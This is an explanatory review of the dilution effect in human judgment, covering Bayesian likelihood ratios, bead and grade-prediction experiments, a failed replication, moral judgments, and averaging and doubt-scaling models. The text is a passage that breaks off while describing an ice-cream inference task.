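# The dilution effect: how irrelevant information weakens judgments from diagnostic facts

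## What is the dilution effect, and how much should an irrelevant fact count?

The dilution effect is people's tendency to draw a weaker conclusion from a telling fact when irrelevant details come with it. People who learn only that a university student studies three hours a week expect poor grades. If they also learn that the student keeps house plants and plays tennis a few times a month, they tend to predict grades nearer the average, although neither detail has any bearing on grades. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) traces the example to experiments that Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley published in 1981, in which the student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week.

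Irrelevant information pulls judgments toward the middle of the scale, whether they start high or low. Perry (2015), in *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments*, asked 149 auditors and other accounting professionals to estimate the risk of misstatements in the accounts of fictitious clients. When the case materials included irrelevant information about the client, high estimates fell and low ones rose. Other researchers have found the effect in product evaluations and probability judgments, and *The Moral Dilution Effect* reports it in judgments of moral character.

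### Diagnostic and nondiagnostic facts

To call this an error, we need a standard for how much a fact should count. Probability theory provides one, the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a fact is if one answer is true than if the other is. Suppose that 20% of students with low grades study three hours a week or less, compared with 4% of students with high grades. The ratio is 20/4, or 5, in favour of low grades. A fact with a ratio above or below 1 is diagnostic and should move a judgment. Now suppose that 30% of students in both groups keep plants. The ratio is 1, so keeping plants is nondiagnostic, or irrelevant.

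Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns these ratios into a judgment. In its odds form it reads

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the odds are the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. If low and high grades seem equally likely at the start, the prior odds are 1. The three hours of study multiply them by 5, and odds of 5 to 1 are a probability of 5/6, about 83%. The plants multiply the odds by 1, which leaves them at 5. Ten more facts of the same kind would leave them there too. As Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, points out, a judgment that follows neutral information ought to be numerically identical to the judgment before it. An irrelevant fact should count for nothing, in either direction and in any quantity.

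Whether a fact is irrelevant depends on the question. Knowing that a student plays tennis is little help in predicting their grades, but a good deal of help in predicting whether they will join the tennis club. Relevance also depends on what else is known. Knowing that a student is taking only one course may not help predict their grades by itself, but it changes how to interpret the fact that they study three hours a week. To show dilution, an experimenter therefore has to establish that the added details are neutral both on their own and in combination with the other facts.

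Tetlock and Boettger asked other students to judge which details were nondiagnostic. They had 45 undergraduates rate 50 pieces of information as pointing to high grades, pointing to low grades or having no value, and kept a detail as nondiagnostic only if at least 80% of the raters gave it no value. Fifteen more students then judged the chosen details as a set and still found them uninformative. A student who is cheerful and plays some tennis might still sound like an average student, which would make a prediction nearer the average reasonable. To check for this, they asked 40 more raters, most of whom said that the details did not point to average grades either. These careful checks establish what students believe about the details, but the true likelihood ratios remain unknown. An experiment with beads provides a case where the ratio is exactly 1.

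### Shanteau's beads

In 1975, the psychologist James Shanteau published an experiment that *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* (Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) describes as one of the earliest demonstrations of dilution. There were two boxes of red and white beads, one 70% white and the other 30% white. The experimenter drew beads from one box, putting each back before drawing the next, and participants did not know which box it was. In one condition the beads came out white, white, white, red, white, red. After every second bead, participants estimated the probability that the beads came from the mostly white box.

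The probability of drawing a white bead is 0.7 from the mostly white box and 0.3 from the other, a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. For two white beads, the ratio is (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4. If the two boxes are equally likely at the start, the correct odds are then 5.4 to 1 in favor of the mostly white box, a probability of about 84%. A red bead has the opposite ratio, 0.3/0.7, so a white bead and a red one together give exactly 1, and the second and third pairs should leave the probability at 84%.

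| Beads so far | Likelihood ratio of the latest pair | Correct probability | Mean judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 5.4 | 84% | 69.3% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 1 | 84% | 64.0% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 1 | 84% | 60.6% |

The participants made two separate errors. They made the first before any neutral bead appeared. After two white beads they said 69.3% when they should have said 84%. Their estimate corresponds to odds of about 2.3 to 1, which is what a single white bead would justify. Psychologists call this excess of caution conservatism. *Behavioral Decision Theory*, a review of the field by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), reports that by 1971 conservatism was the main finding of research that compared people's judgments with Bayes' rule. It did not lessen when researchers replaced the beads or poker chips with male and female Polish surnames, and people who improved after hearing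 the correct answers did worse again when the task changed.

The other error is dilution itself. After the two white beads, the participants' mean judgment was 69.3%, or 19.3 points above an even chance. The first neutral pair lowered it to 64.0% and the second to 60.6%, so four beads that carried no information on balance removed 8.7 of those points, a little under half. This is more clearly an error than the first, because the figure of 84% assumes that the boxes were equally likely at the start, whereas a pair with a ratio of 1 should not change the judgment whatever the starting probability.

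Lopes (1985), in *Averaging rules and adjustment processes in Bayesian inference*, lists three explanations for conservatism: people underrate how diagnostic a sample is, combine samples incorrectly, or avoid the ends of the rating scale. Underrating the two white beads or avoiding extreme numbers would explain an answer of 69.3%, but neither explains why people would move back toward 50% after seeing a neutral pair. That shift suggests that people combine evidence incorrectly, as would happen if they averaged the pieces instead of multiplying the likelihood ratios.

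Another possible explanation is that people judged by the proportion of white beads. Under Bayes' rule, only the surplus of white beads over red matters here, and it stays at two after the first pair. But the proportion of white beads drops from 100% to 75% and then to 67%, and the judgments drop with it. Slovic and colleagues cite several experiments of this type in which people's answers mainly followed the proportion of colours in the sample.

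The beads are a cleaner test than the plants, though not a perfect one. Each neutral pair consists of two diagnostic beads that cancel out, and in this sequence the red one always came last. Someone who gave the latest bead extra weight would lower their rating for that reason alone. This is a real concern because in two similar experiments that Lopes ran, the final ratings of 22 of the 80 volunteers reflected only the second of two samples. The group average could therefore fall even if some people kept their ratings unchanged, because others mostly disregarded the earlier beads.

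### Which of the two judgments is wrong?

Dilution is the difference between a judgment made from a diagnostic fact alone and one made from the same fact with irrelevant details added. The judgment with the added details isn't necessarily worse. It was worse with the beads, because 69.3% was already too low and 60.6% was lower still. But Slovic and colleagues describe tasks in which people's conclusions were too extreme because the evidence was itself uncertain, as when a doctor infers the state of a patient's lungs from the sound of a thumped chest and then infers a disease from the state of the lungs. In such cases, an irrelevant detail that pulls a judgment toward the middle may, by luck, bring it closer to the truth.

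Something like this has turned up in experiments on dilution itself. In *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, participants judged likelihood ratios directly from simple visual material, so the researchers could check each answer against the correct one. Participants judged the mixture of diagnostic and nondiagnostic evidence accurately but overestimated the diagnostic evidence when it stood alone. Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, found the effect in five experiments and also concluded that it did not come from combining evidence badly. They attributed it to how people treat missing evidence. The drop in the bead experiment is still an error on any starting assumption. But these results mean that when two groups' predictions differ and there is no correct answer to compare them to, as with the student with the plants, the difference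 alone cannot show which group was wrong.

Some researchers also use the term for cases in which the added information is weak evidence on the same side. Hotaling and colleagues give the example of a man on trial for robbing a bank. One witness is confident that she saw him do it. Another did not get a clear view and can say only that the robber was a man of the defendant's height and race. The second account fits the defendant and rules out many other people, so its likelihood ratio is above 1 and belief in his guilt should rise a little, but it usually falls. Lowering belief when it should rise is a clearer mistake than changing it in response to an irrelevant fact.

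### Dilution and information overload

Extra material can also weaken the influence of a fact by hiding it. *Disclosure reform an idea worth pursuing*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Compliance Week, complains that a crucial figure is hard to miss in a five-page document but nearly impossible to find in a filing of more than 300 pages. One reader may never notice the figure and so give it no weight, while another may run out of time before finding it or seeing what it implies. Both are cases of information overload, in which people have more information than they can process in the time available and make worse decisions as a result. Research on overload starts from limits on attention. For example, *Effects of Information Overload on Financial Markets* (Bernales, Valenzuela and Zer, 2023) studies what happens to share prices and trading when investors can take in only so much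 news.

Dilution doesn't require such a limit. The reader has seen the fact and has time to think about it, but gives it less weight because of the other information around it. Six beads are too few to overload anyone. Tetlock and Boettger's participants read a short description and then had five minutes to think and write down their thoughts, and the irrelevant details still moderated their predictions. A rough way to tell dilution from overload is to ask the reader afterwards what the document said. A reader who can't repeat the decisive fact may never have taken it in, but one who can, and still judges less firmly than a person who saw only that fact, has probably diluted it.

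Dilution should be kept separate from overload because the remedies differ. An index or a search box helps a reader who would otherwise miss the figure on page 212, but it does little for one who has read the figure and gives it less weight because of the 211 pages before it. The obvious cure for overload is more time, whereas a moderate shortage of time seems to reduce dilution among auditors. Margheim, Kelley and Pattison (2005), in *An Empirical Analysis Of The Effects Of Auditor Time Budget Pressure*, summarise two earlier experiments, by Choo and by Glover, which suggested that auditors judge better as deadline pressure rises from low to moderate, because they make less use of irrelevant cues. Choo's work indicated that under heavier pressure they begin to ignore relevant cues as well, and their performance declines.

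Being busy may not protect people from dilution. Perry compared accounting professionals under different workloads and did not consistently find that workload had a significant effect on their judgments. Any trend was toward more dilution when the workload was high.

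## Do irrelevant details about a person weaken predictions, and do the findings replicate?

In one of the experiments that gave the dilution effect its name, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley asked participants to predict how strong an electric shock a student would tolerate. Fein and Hilton (1992) report in *Attitudes toward Groups and Behavioral Intentions toward individual Group Members* that participants who knew only the student's major expected an engineering student to tolerate stronger shocks than a music student. The gap shrank when participants also learned something irrelevant, such as that the student was Catholic.

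The experiment on study hours and grades had the same structure. A separate group had already judged the added details, including the plants, completely irrelevant. Yet according to Tetlock and Boettger, these details made the predictions less extreme, sometimes dramatically so.

The people who called the plants irrelevant were rating how useful each item was, a task that invites scepticism, while the people who predicted grades were reading a description of a person. The two groups treated the same details differently, but no individual contradicted themselves. Nobody asked the second group whether the plants were useful, so we don't know what they would have said. Zukier, who published further experiments with the same result in 1982, addressed a related worry by checking that details that looked useless one at a time still looked useless as a set.

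The two experiments also dilute different kinds of evidence. Hours of study are reasonable evidence about grades, but a student's subject is much poorer evidence about tolerance of electric shocks, and the expectation that engineers are tougher than musicians is a stereotype. Fein and Hilton describe this line of research as showing that irrelevant details can weaken the influence of stereotypes on judgments of individuals. If the stereotype is false, the participants who heard that the student was Catholic made the better predictions.

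### How big was the original effect?

In their version of the grade experiment, Tetlock and Boettger told participants to predict a grade average of 3.0, about the average at their university, if they felt they had no useful information. Among participants who did not expect to have to explain their answers, those who saw only the hours of study made predictions that were on average 0.575 of a grade point away from 3.0. For those who also read the irrelevant details, the average was 0.315. The details therefore reduced the average distance from 3.0 by 45%, close to the reduction that the neutral beads produced in Shanteau's experiment.

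Psychologists usually compare effects by dividing the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary within a group. Tetlock and Boettger's test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 0.24 grade points, so the difference of 0.26 is 1.1 standard deviations. For a second task, judging how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser, the same calculation gives about 0.7. Both effects would be considered large in psychology.

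But each of these comparisons involved only 20 people per group. With groups that small, a difference has to be at least 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.5 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in three, and the measured effect would then be at least 0.64. If journals mostly publish significant results, a literature of small experiments will make an effect look larger than it is, and can even make a nonexistent effect look real.

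The early successes were also not fully independent. When several details had done about equally well in their pretest, Tetlock and Boettger chose the ones that Nisbett and Zukier had already used. That was a sensible way to reproduce the finding, but some of the evidence therefore comes from the same few facts about plants, tennis and dating. If those facts were peculiar in some way, the same peculiarity would be present in every experiment that used them.

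Participants in the early experiments also had only a single diagnostic fact to predict from, such as hours of study or a university subject. Two mock-jury experiments examined the effect of having more. In the first, participants judged a criminal case that included positive, negative or neutral information about the defendant's character. This information changed their attitude to the defendant but did not dilute their judgments of guilt. The case contained more diagnostic evidence than the materials of earlier studies, so the researchers varied the amount in the second experiment. Dilution appeared only when there was little diagnostic evidence. The response scale in both experiments also had no stated midpoint, so jurors who felt unsure had no recommended answer to fall back on, whereas Tetlock and Boettger's participants had 3.0.

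### The failed replication

These limits did little to reduce confidence in the basic finding. Dalal, Sassaman and Zhu (2020), in *The Impact of Nondiagnostic Information on Selection Decision Making*, wrote that laboratory, field and observational studies had shown it to be robust. They were advising people who hire staff. They cite a figure that 70% of these people look up candidates on social networking sites, where they come across a lot of information irrelevant to the job.

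Some of their examples are about a different problem. They cite an experiment in which people thought a female candidate for a technology job was less skilled than a male one and were less willing to hire her. Gender is irrelevant to the job, but in that experiment it biased judgments against women, whereas dilution would make strong candidates look weaker and weak ones look stronger. An employer might be biased against women without being prone to dilution. The review also describes people who saw only the diagnostic fact as predicting grades more accurately, and illustrates this with Robert, the student in Tetlock and Boettger's materials. But Robert was fictitious, so he had no real grades against which to check the predictions.

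Two years later, the basic finding did not replicate in its largest test. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, had 796 people predict a student's grade average. They preregistered the study, recording their plan in advance so that they could not change the hypothesis to fit the results. Every participant received diagnostic information that pointed to either high or low grades. Some also received irrelevant details, such as the fact that the student describes himself as a cheerful person, which Tetlock and Boettger had also used. The predictions showed no evidence of dilution.

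The study was almost certainly large enough to detect the effect of 1.1 standard deviations that Tetlock and Boettger's figures imply. If about half the participants saw the irrelevant details, an experiment with 796 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, less than a fifth of that size. Highhouse and colleagues also describe their manipulation as strong, so the diagnostic information should have produced extreme predictions that left plenty of room for dilution.

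They also used stimulus sampling, which means giving different participants different examples of the same kind of material so that the result does not depend on one set of details. This may partly explain the discrepancy. Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, concluded that Nisbett's details diluted predictions because they happened to make the student fit the category less well, and that other irrelevant details can leave a prediction unchanged or even strengthen it. If they are right, a broad sample could include some details that weaken predictions and some that strengthen them, and the average effect could be near zero. An experiment with one fixed set would then show dilution or not depending on which details the experimenter picked.

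The original results would then still hold, but they would matter less, because recruiters and judges can't choose which irrelevant facts appear in a file. If the effect disappears when researchers vary the details, the general claim that irrelevant information weakens predictions is wrong, at least for grades, and should be limited to certain kinds of detail. Highhouse and colleagues conclude that the effect is "not as robust as has been claimed" and that its implications for choosing employees are unclear.

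### Details that only seem relevant

Researchers had suspected long before this that some details dilute more than others. In three studies published in 1989, Fein and Hilton separated two kinds of irrelevant information. Some facts are useless for the judgment being made but useful for many other judgments about people. Someone's relationship with their parents, for example, is little help in deciding how health-conscious they are, though it seems to reveal a good deal about them. Other facts are useless for almost any judgment, such as that the person bought a notebook before the first class of term. Facts like the relationship with parents consistently weakened the influence of a stereotype, while facts like the notebook purchase weakened it very little.

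In their 1992 experiment, Fein and Hilton applied the distinction to voting. Democrats and Republicans read about a political candidate from one of the two parties and said whether they would vote for him. A candidate's party alone strongly predicts how a partisan will vote. Irrelevant details weakened the link between participants' opinion of the party and their willingness to vote for the candidate, and seemingly relevant details weakened it more.

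Seth's (2022) master's thesis at Lund University, *When judging candidate's, less is more*, took up the same idea in response to the failed replication. In it, 145 participants evaluated the same 15 job candidates. One group saw only diagnostic information. A second group also saw obviously irrelevant facts about hobbies, siblings and favourite food, which did not affect their judgments. A third group saw personality traits unrelated to performance and a self-description by the candidate. This group ranked the candidates differently, and its members disagreed more with one another about individual candidates.

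This does not fully explain the failed replication. Highhouse's participants might have ignored obviously useless details, but at least some of the details they saw were seemingly relevant and should have weakened their predictions. For example, one student described himself as cheerful. Because this is a self-description and cheerfulness is a personality trait, the detail is seemingly relevant by Seth's classification and probably by Fein and Hilton's.

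Seth's result also differs from pure dilution, which would pull all the candidates toward the middle without changing their order. Here, some candidates rose in the ranking and others fell. The greater disagreement fits a suggestion by Fein and Hilton that, when a detail seems relevant, some people may decide they have little to go on and give a neutral answer, while others read a meaning into it. Since the detail has no real bearing on the question, those meanings should vary from person to person, some favourable and some unfavourable. In a group that started with strong views, this variation can bring the average closer to the middle even if few people have deliberately moderated their opinion.

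An average over hundreds of participants may show a mild shift toward caution even when individuals moved a long way in different directions. This matters to anyone who relies on a single reader, because they get that person's judgment rather than the average.

Experiments on persuasion do not fit this distinction well. *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide* reports no dilution on any measure when a weak claim was added to two strong ones, whether the claims were positive or negative. It compares this result with an earlier study in which completely irrelevant information produced dilution and moderately diluting information did not, which is nearly the reverse of what Fein and Hilton found. The materials differ, though. A weak argument for a position still counts slightly in its favour, whereas someone's relationship with their parents has no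 bearing on their health-consciousness. The groups were also fairly small, with 44 people in the one given positive claims including a weak one, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The effect of an irrelevant clue can depend on how it is presented. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) examines how people revise a belief about which of two states is true as clues arrive. When a clue was narrative with no diagnostic value, people frequently returned to a probability of exactly 0.5, discarding everything they had learned from earlier clues. These resets became rare when the researchers replaced such clues with messages saying outright that there was no information, although the background story and the statistics stayed the same. A reset to 0.5 is far more drastic than the partial retreat in the grade experiments. The results suggest that people go wrong because they treat an uninformative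 clue as if it must mean something, and that they mostly stop doing so when told it is uninformative.

Even when people receive evidence in steps, whether they ignore the neutral pieces depends on the task. *Fooling Yourself* also cites experiments that LaBella and Koehler published in 2004, in which people received evidence one piece at a time and largely ignored the neutral pieces. Shanteau's participants also received their evidence in steps, but they did not ignore the neutral pairs of beads.

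### Judgments of moral character

The strongest recent evidence for dilution comes from moral judgment rather than prediction. *The Moral Dilution Effect*, published in October 2025, reports four studies with 2,535 participants in total. Participants read descriptions of people who had behaved well or badly and evaluated them morally. When the descriptions included irrelevant information, participants judged those who had behaved badly less harshly and those who had behaved well less favourably.

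The researchers found that the effect was not explained by ordinary details making a wrongdoer seem more human and so attracting some sympathy. The results for good actors also count against this explanation, because sympathy should have improved judgments of them too, but readers gave them less credit.

The effect was more robust for bad actors than for good ones. Tetlock and Boettger found no such asymmetry in grade predictions, where participants moved as far from the average for the hard-working student as for the idle one. If the asymmetry holds up, irrelevant details help the reputations of people who have behaved badly more reliably than they hurt those of people who have behaved well.

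Chance is unlikely to explain why dilution appeared in these studies but not in the replication with grades, since both were large. One difference is that people have a simple theory of how study leads to grades, which gives them a reason to set other facts aside. They have no comparably simple theory of moral character. Almost anything about a person can seem to hint at what they are like, so a detail that is clearly irrelevant to predicting grades may look faintly relevant to judging character. This would fit Fein and Hilton's distinction, but testing it would require comparing the two judgments using the same details, which nobody has done yet.

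As with the fictitious student's grades, there is no correct score for how bad someone is, so these studies can't show that the irrelevant information made the judgments less accurate.

### Predictions about real people

Some research on hiring and admissions avoids this problem by asking for predictions about real people whose later performance is on record. *Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction* (Niessen, Kausel and Neumann, 2022) describes two such studies. In both, some participants received information from an unstructured interview, a conversation without fixed questions, in addition to better predictors, and this made their predictions less accurate. Participants in the first study (Dana and colleagues, 2013) observed the interviews themselves, while those in the second (Kausel and colleagues, 2016) received someone else's ratings of the interview. In the 2016 study,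 the loss of accuracy was linked to giving the interview ratings too much weight and the better predictors too little.

These studies demonstrate an error, which the experiments with Robert could not do, but the error is broader than the dilution effect, though related to it. An unstructured interview has some value in predicting performance, but not much, so it should get a little weight. Participants who gave it too much would also have rated candidates who interviewed well too high and those who interviewed badly too low. This can make predictions less accurate without making them less extreme.

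Niessen and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment on how the form of weak information affects the weight people give it. Sixty-eight psychology students predicted the first-year results of real applicants to their own programme from school grades, an admission test and a personal statement. The students knew that the grades and the test were good predictors and the statement a poor one. They saw either the statement itself or only a numerical rating of it, made by them or by someone else. They gave somewhat more weight to the statement itself than to the ratings, but their predictions were no less accurate. Because they always had either the statement or a rating of it, the experiment did not test how accurate they would have been without either.

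### How large and how reliable is the effect?

There seems to be no meta-analysis of the dilution effect, which would pool the available experiments to estimate its average size. Without one, the large studies deserve the most weight, and their results differ depending on what people are judging.

The best estimate is that irrelevant details have little or no average effect on predictions of grades. The replication would probably have detected an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about 0.05 of a grade point if answers vary as much as they did among Tetlock and Boettger's participants. In Tetlock and Boettger's study, irrelevant details moved predictions by 0.26 of a grade point. Particular details could still have substantial effects in either direction, even if the average effect is small.

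Dilution looks real for moral judgments, especially judgments of people who have behaved badly, but the evidence comes from one set of four studies that no independent team has yet repeated. The grade experiments had more support than this in 1989, from several papers and two kinds of prediction, though with far fewer participants.

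## Do people average evidence when they should add it up?

Even if irrelevant details have little effect on predictions of grades, neutral beads clearly weakened people's judgments about Shanteau's boxes. An old explanation is that people average pieces of evidence when they should add them up. Shanteau published the bead experiment as *Averaging versus multiplying combination rules of inference judgment*, a title that names the two rules at issue. (Multiplying likelihood ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms.)

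### The averaging model

The averaging rule comes from the psychologist Norman Anderson, who described a judgment as a weighted mean:

judgment = (w₀s₀ + Σwᵢsᵢ) / (w₀ + Σwᵢ)

s₀ is the person's view before seeing any evidence, and each sᵢ is the answer that one piece of evidence suggests on its own. The weights, w, are how much each value counts, and Σ means a sum over all the pieces of evidence.

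Suppose someone is judging the probability that a student has low grades. They start at 0.5 and then read a fact that suggests 0.9. If both have a weight of 1, the judgment is (0.5 + 0.9)/2, or 0.70. Now they read three neutral details, each of which suggests 0.5 and has a weight of 0.5. These add 0.75 to the top of the fraction and 1.5 to the bottom, so the judgment falls to 2.15/3.5, or 0.61. If the person gives the details a weight of 0 instead, the judgment stays at 0.70.

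Bayes' rule works differently. Taking logarithms turns its multiplication into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log likelihood ratio

A fact that should raise someone's probability estimate from 0.5 to 0.9 has a likelihood ratio of 9. A neutral detail has a ratio of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so adding any number of neutral details should leave the estimate unchanged.

| Neutral details | Judgment by averaging | Judgment by adding log-odds |
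|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

The first row shows that averaging can produce conservatism as well as dilution. Averaging still gives weight to the starting view after the evidence arrives, so the judgment reaches only 0.70 when it should reach 0.90. Averaging alone could therefore explain both errors in the bead experiment.

Averaging can also cause supporting evidence to weaken a judgment. Suppose the person learns a second fact that points weakly to low grades and suggests a probability of 0.6, or a ratio of 1.5. The correct odds rise from 9 to 13.5, a probability of 0.93. But if the second fact also has a weight of 1, the average falls from 0.70 to 0.67. Under an averaging rule, new evidence strengthens a judgment only if it suggests a more extreme probability than the person's current one. This would explain why belief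 in the bank robber's guilt usually falls after the second witness, who saw only a man of the right height and race.

Another test of averaging is to give people two equally strong facts. If people average and give their starting view little weight, the second fact should hardly matter, because the average of 0.9 and 0.9 is still about 0.9. Sanborn, Tripp and colleagues (2017) note in *Combination rules in information integration*, a collection of experimental data, that people who read two independent pieces of written evidence for the same conclusion are often no more convinced than people who read one. They add that a second piece does make people more convinced when the same evidence is presented in a perceptual task, such as judging a picture.

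Averaging is the right rule for some problems. If one thermometer reads 18 degrees and another reads 22, the best estimate is about 20, not 40. For independent, unbiased measurements that differ in precision, the best estimate has the same form as Anderson's formula, with more weight on the more precise measurements. People who average evidence about a yes-or-no question may be using a method that works well for estimating quantities. But under either rule, an irrelevant detail should have no effect, just as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees should get a weight of 0.

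The averaging model fits the bead judgments closely. In the model, each white bead counts as 100% and each red bead as 0%. Every bead has a weight of 1, and the starting view of 50% has the weight of 3.2 beads. This gives 69.2%, 63.9% and 60.9%, compared with the participants' mean judgments of 69.3%, 64.0% and 60.6%. Only the 3.2 had to be chosen to fit the data.

We would expect the same fit if people simply judged by the proportion of white beads, because the same arithmetic is a sensible way to estimate the share of white beads in a box of unknown composition. The fit therefore does not prove that people average evidence about which box they have.

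A more general problem is that the model does not specify the weights. LaBella and Koehler found in 2004 that neutral evidence diluted probability judgments under some conditions and strengthened them under others, an effect they called confirmation. Averaging cannot produce confirmation as long as neutral evidence counts as 0.5, because a mean always moves toward the new value. The model can fit the result only if people take the neutral evidence to favour what they already believe. It can also fit the failed replication with grades if the irrelevant details are given a weight of 0. Because the model can fit dilution, confirmation or no effect after the fact, it does not predict any of them in advance. A better test is to keep the evidence the same and change how people are likely to combine it.

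### Whole and split faces

Hotaling and colleagues did this with pictures of faces. They wanted to explain why research on judgment often finds that people combine information badly, whereas research on perception often finds that they combine it almost as well as Bayes' rule allows. They suspected that the difference came from the type of processing. People recognise a face automatically, but they have to combine numbers or written statements deliberately, and may then fall back on something like averaging.

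Nineteen students at Indiana University judged whether test faces looked more like the head of the Jones family or the head of the Smith family. Each test face appeared for two seconds between the two men's faces. The researchers had made the test faces by blending the two men's faces on a computer, so that a face might be 75% Jones and 25% Smith. They blended the top and bottom halves separately to control how strongly each half pointed to a family. In a preliminary session, they set weak, medium and strong levels of resemblance for each student.

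The students sometimes saw only half a face, sometimes both halves in their normal position, and sometimes both halves with one shifted sideways. The researchers expected the shift to disrupt automatic recognition and force the students to judge each half separately. They told the students to treat the two halves as a single face even when one was shifted.

In the main trials, both halves of a face pointed to the same family, so the weaker half was always relevant and seeing it should have helped. To test this, the researchers subtracted the students' accuracy on the stronger half of each face from their accuracy on the whole face. A negative score means that a student did better without the weaker half.

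Students chose correctly for 91% of normal faces and 87% of split faces. The second half raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points when the face was normal and lowered it by 1.9 points when the face was split. Scores were worse when the two halves differed more in strength. This fits averaging, since the average of two equally strong pieces of evidence is as strong as either one, but adding a weak piece to a strong one lowers the average.

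Dilution was clearest for split faces with one strong half and one weak half, where accuracy was significantly lower than for the strong half alone. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and it included only 19 people, so it needs repeating. Students were also more accurate on half faces than the researchers had intended, which left little room for a second half to improve accuracy. That might hide a benefit, but it would not by itself lower accuracy.

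Hotaling and colleagues then modeled how the students decided. In their model, a viewer takes a series of quick samples, each from the top half of the face, the bottom half or the whole face. Each sample moves a running tally one step toward Jones or Smith, and the viewer answers when the tally reaches a threshold.

When the researchers fitted the model to the data, a sample from a strong half moved the tally in the right direction 64% of the time and a sample from a weak half 54% of the time. A viewer who switches evenly between the two is therefore right on 59% of steps, which is worse than looking only at the strong half. A sample of the whole face combines the evidence correctly, by multiplying the odds:

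(0.64/0.36) × (0.54/0.46) ≈ 2.09

Odds of 2.09 to 1 equal a probability of about 68%, which is higher than for either half alone. The model fitted best when viewers of normal faces took 30% of their samples from the whole face. The researchers assumed that viewers of split faces took no samples from the whole.

By these figures, a step is right about 62% of the time for a normal face with one strong and one weak half, compared with 64% for the strong half alone. The normal arrangement reduces dilution in the model but doesn't eliminate it, because viewers still switch between the halves most of the time.

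The students seem to have sometimes switched between halves and sometimes combined them correctly. A version of the model with only switching could not explain why two weak halves of a normal face were better than one, and a version with only correct combining could not explain why accuracy ever fell. The fit gives the model limited support, since the researchers adjusted eight numbers to fit 34 data points. They also acknowledge that their evidence for the difference between automatic and deliberate processing is indirect. Splitting a face makes it unfamiliar as well as harder to see as a unit.

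If they are right about the difference, written material should be prone to dilution, because a reader gets facts about a student one sentence at a time and has to put them together, much as the students had to with the split faces.

### Adding more neutral information

The averaging and face models both start from what each piece of evidence suggests. People may also keep a separate count of evidence that tells them nothing, and grow less sure as it rises. Baranski and Petrusic proposed this idea, the doubt-scaling model, in 1998. The model describes a choice between two answers, A and B, using three counters. At each moment, the evidence adds to the counter for A, the counter for B or a third counter for evidence that favours neither. The person answers when one counter reaches its threshold. If the third counter reaches its threshold first, they guess. Otherwise they choose A or B, and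 are less confident the higher the third counter is.

Kohl, Sauer and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making*, ran what they believe to be the first direct tests of this model. Participants watched a grid of flickering blue, orange and white pixels and decided whether blue or orange was more common. The white pixels, which were irrelevant to the answer, made up none, a sixth, a third or half of the grid. The more common colour accounted for 55% of the coloured pixels on easy trials and 52% on hard ones.

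The first experiment, with 47 participants in the analysis, added white pixels in two ways. For one group, white pixels replaced coloured ones in a grid of constant size. For the other, the number of coloured pixels stayed at 529 and the grid grew to fit the white ones. In the first group, the share of high-confidence answers fell from 62% with no white pixels to 29% when half the grid was white. In the second, it fell from 59% to 31%. White pixels therefore made people less confident even when they displaced no useful evidence.

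The similarity between the groups supports the doubt-scaling model, in which only the proportions of the three kinds of evidence matter. Averaging would produce much the same result, because a weighted mean also depends mainly on each item's share of the total weight, so the experiment does not show which rule people follow.

Participants also became less accurate, and generally slower, as the amount of white increased. The same happened in a second experiment, in which 20 people chose a colour without rating their confidence. The quickest answers generally lost more accuracy than the slow ones, as the doubt-scaling model predicts. This pattern would be expected if white pixels led people to make fast guesses.

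But the loss of accuracy makes the loss of confidence harder to interpret, because people who are wrong more often should be less confident. They might be wrong more often simply because nobody can take in a whole flickering grid at once. Suppose that someone can register 100 pixels, and that 55% of the coloured ones are blue. Blue will be in the majority about 82% of the time if all 100 are coloured, but only about 72% of the time if half are white, because the person then has just 50 coloured pixels to go on. Missing evidence in this way is closer to overload than to dilution. Kohl and colleagues accept that their experiments cannot rule out explanations of this kind, in which neutral information acts as noise and makes the useful evidence harder to pick out.

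One result from the first experiment looks more like dilution. Participants could tell the colours apart about equally well with no white pixels and with one-sixth white, but they were less confident with the white. But in the second experiment, people performed best with no white, so a small amount of neutral material may reduce accuracy more than the first experiment suggests.

The white pixels may also have been less neutral than the researchers intended. Participants leaned toward answering orange when there were few white pixels and toward blue when there were many. Kohl and colleagues therefore measured how well people could distinguish the two colours separately from any preference for one answer. This makes the accuracy results more trustworthy, though it does not show how the white pixels looked to participants.

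### When the judgment from the fact alone is too strong

The explanations so far are based on the assumption that people make a mistake when they combine weak or neutral evidence with strong evidence. The five experiments by Sanborn and colleagues contradict this assumption. People judged the mixture about right but overrated the diagnostic evidence when they saw it alone.

The data that Sanborn and colleagues released include a task about ice cream. Participants saw two boxes on a screen, showing the ice creams and cones that two shops had sold that day. They then saw a customer's purchase, which could be an ice cream, a cone or both, and judged how much more likely the purchase was to have come from one shop than the other. The correct answer came from counting. If shop A had sold six items like the customer's and shop B had sold two, the evidence favoured shop A by 3 to 1.

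In this design, if a cone favours shop A by 2 to 1 and the customer is also holding an ice cream that both shops sell equally often, the correct answer is still 2 to 1. A participant who gives a higher number for the cone alone than for the cone with the ice cream shows the dilution effect. But if the answer for the pair is close to 2 to 1, the neutral ice cream has not pushed the participant's judgment below the correct value.

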